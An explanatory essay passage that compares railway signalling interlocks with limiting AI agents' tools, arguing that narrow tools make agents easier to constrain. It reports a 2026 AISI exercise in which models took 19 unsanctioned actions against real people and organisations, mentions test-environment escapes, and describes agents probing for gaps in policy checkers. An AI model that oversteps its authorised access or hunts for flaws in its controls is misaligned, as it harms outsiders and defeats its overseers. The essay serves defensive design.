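According to Byles, railways need signalling because rails hold a train to its course. A ship's captain or a carriage driver can steer around an obstacle, but a train driver can only stop, and somebody else chooses the route. It is easy to control where trains go because they can turn only at points.

An agent's tools confine it much as interlocking confines a train. But a signaller's request for a route has only one meaning, whereas an email function sends whatever the model writes. An agent whose tools accept only order numbers and amounts is therefore much more like a train than one that writes messages.

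The signal box that opened at York in 1951 could set 827 routes, which make 341,551 pairs. Engineers can list the conflicting pairs without considering every pair separately, because the track plan shows which routes share or cross a piece of track. A large number of possible actions is not in itself a problem for restricting an AI agent either. If a shop has 10,000 orders and refunds can be any amount from a penny to £50, an agent could make 50 million different refund calls, but one comparison with the limit is enough to check the amount in any of them.

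Agents have nothing like a track plan to show which actions conflict. Two permitted actions may conflict because of what a document means or what the user wanted. In tests by Tiffany and colleagues, about a third of attacks on long tasks could still succeed through a series of permitted calls. For agents with general tools, this is a serious difference from railways, and better rule-checking software will not remove it.

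**Safe stopping.** An interlocking can refuse a request because a train waiting at a red signal is usually safe. An agent waiting for permission is usually safe too, although one that stops between two prescriptions may not be. Trains can also stop in dangerous places, as the rear carriages did on the hill near Armagh, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Developers can often reduce it by designing tasks that are safe to interrupt.

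**Looking for gaps.** Signallers mostly want to get trains through, and few look for ways to defeat the locking, but some have. In 1967 the signaller at Connington moved the points under an express by essentially the sequence that Tyler had described 97 years before. He had less than two seconds to do it because engineers had added locks since then.

Railway reliability figures are a poor guide to AI agents, because a persistent agent may try far more alternatives than any signaller would, and whatever works for one copy of it may work for the others. One American company told the Commission that its automatic signals had worked 19 million times in five years with only two dangerous failures. Those failures were presumably caused by wear or weather, which nobody could produce at will. Even if a mistake in a policy checker affects only one input in 19 million, an agent or attacker who finds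 that input can use it every time.

### Nineteen unauthorised actions in 122 runs

A case from July 2026 shows how much the last difference matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The most serious attempt failed because a person reviewing the agent's work rejected it.

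AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools for the task, so they did not need to break out of anything. It had not expected them to use that access on real people. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the problem as access wider than the authority the agents were meant to have. This differs from an escape, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed escapes from test environments too.

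The 10 runs in 122 are not a rate to expect in ordinary use. AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters to measure their full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, although agents also overstepped in some runs without this mistake. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

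Even so, the case is strong evidence against relying on an agent to stay within limits that its developers have neither stated nor enforced. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because experience with earlier models had not made it clear that trained models needed such instructions. It now plans to monitor these tests as they run and to grant internet access only when someone can justify it.

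A narrower tool would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions. If the agents needed software, AISI could have given them a download function that worked only with a fixed store of approved programs. They could have fetched what they needed without being able to send anything out. The store would have had to contain every program the task required, and the test would have been less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. AISI had accepted the wider access for the sake of realism when models were less capable, and it says it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as they improved.

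### Making an agent's job more like a railway

Most of these differences arguably come from how developers choose to set up an agent. Railways also varied in how they were set up, and London's underground lines were easier to protect than ordinary steam railways because they did a simpler job. In 1910 many of the underground lines had automatic signals, approach locking, and a device that stopped any train passing a red signal. Byles considered this arrangement theoretically perfect because it did not depend on people to protect moving trains. He thought it would be very hard to do the same on ordinary steam railways, where fast and slow trains shared tracks in all weathers and most goods trains lacked continuous brakes.

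Developers can simplify an agent's job too. This table compares the returns agent, which has three functions, with a research agent that has a command line and internet access:

| Railway condition | Research agent | Returns agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed paths | It can run almost any program and contact almost anyone | It can look up an order, refund up to £50 or call a member of staff |
| Conflicts can be listed | Only for hazards somebody has thought of | Mostly, for instance two refunds on one order |
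| Stopping is safe | Depends on what it has already changed | Nearly always, since the customer can wait for staff |
| Nobody looks for gaps | It may try many routes to its goal | It may try, but it can vary little except the order and the amount |

Narrowing the job helps with the last difference without changing the model. The returns agent may be as persistent as the research agent, and customers may try to trick it, but there are few places to look for a gap, and a developer can test them thoroughly. The agent can still refund the wrong customer, one of the hazards that a list of actions cannot remove.

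The reply is convincing for work like refunds, bookings and routine payments, where a developer can say in advance what the agent will need to do. It is much less convincing for research, programming and security testing, because people use agents for those jobs partly to find approaches that nobody listed. Some of that work can still be divided between one agent that explores freely in a closed environment with copies of the data and a second that makes the real changes with a few narrow tools. The boundary between them needs the most attention, since anything the first agent writes may influence the second.

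Narrow jobs also tend to expand. Byles warned against treating the signalling of 1910 as a permanent standard, because it suited a particular combination of speed, traffic and equipment. If the shop later gives its returns agent an email tool, the right-hand column of the table will no longer describe that agent.
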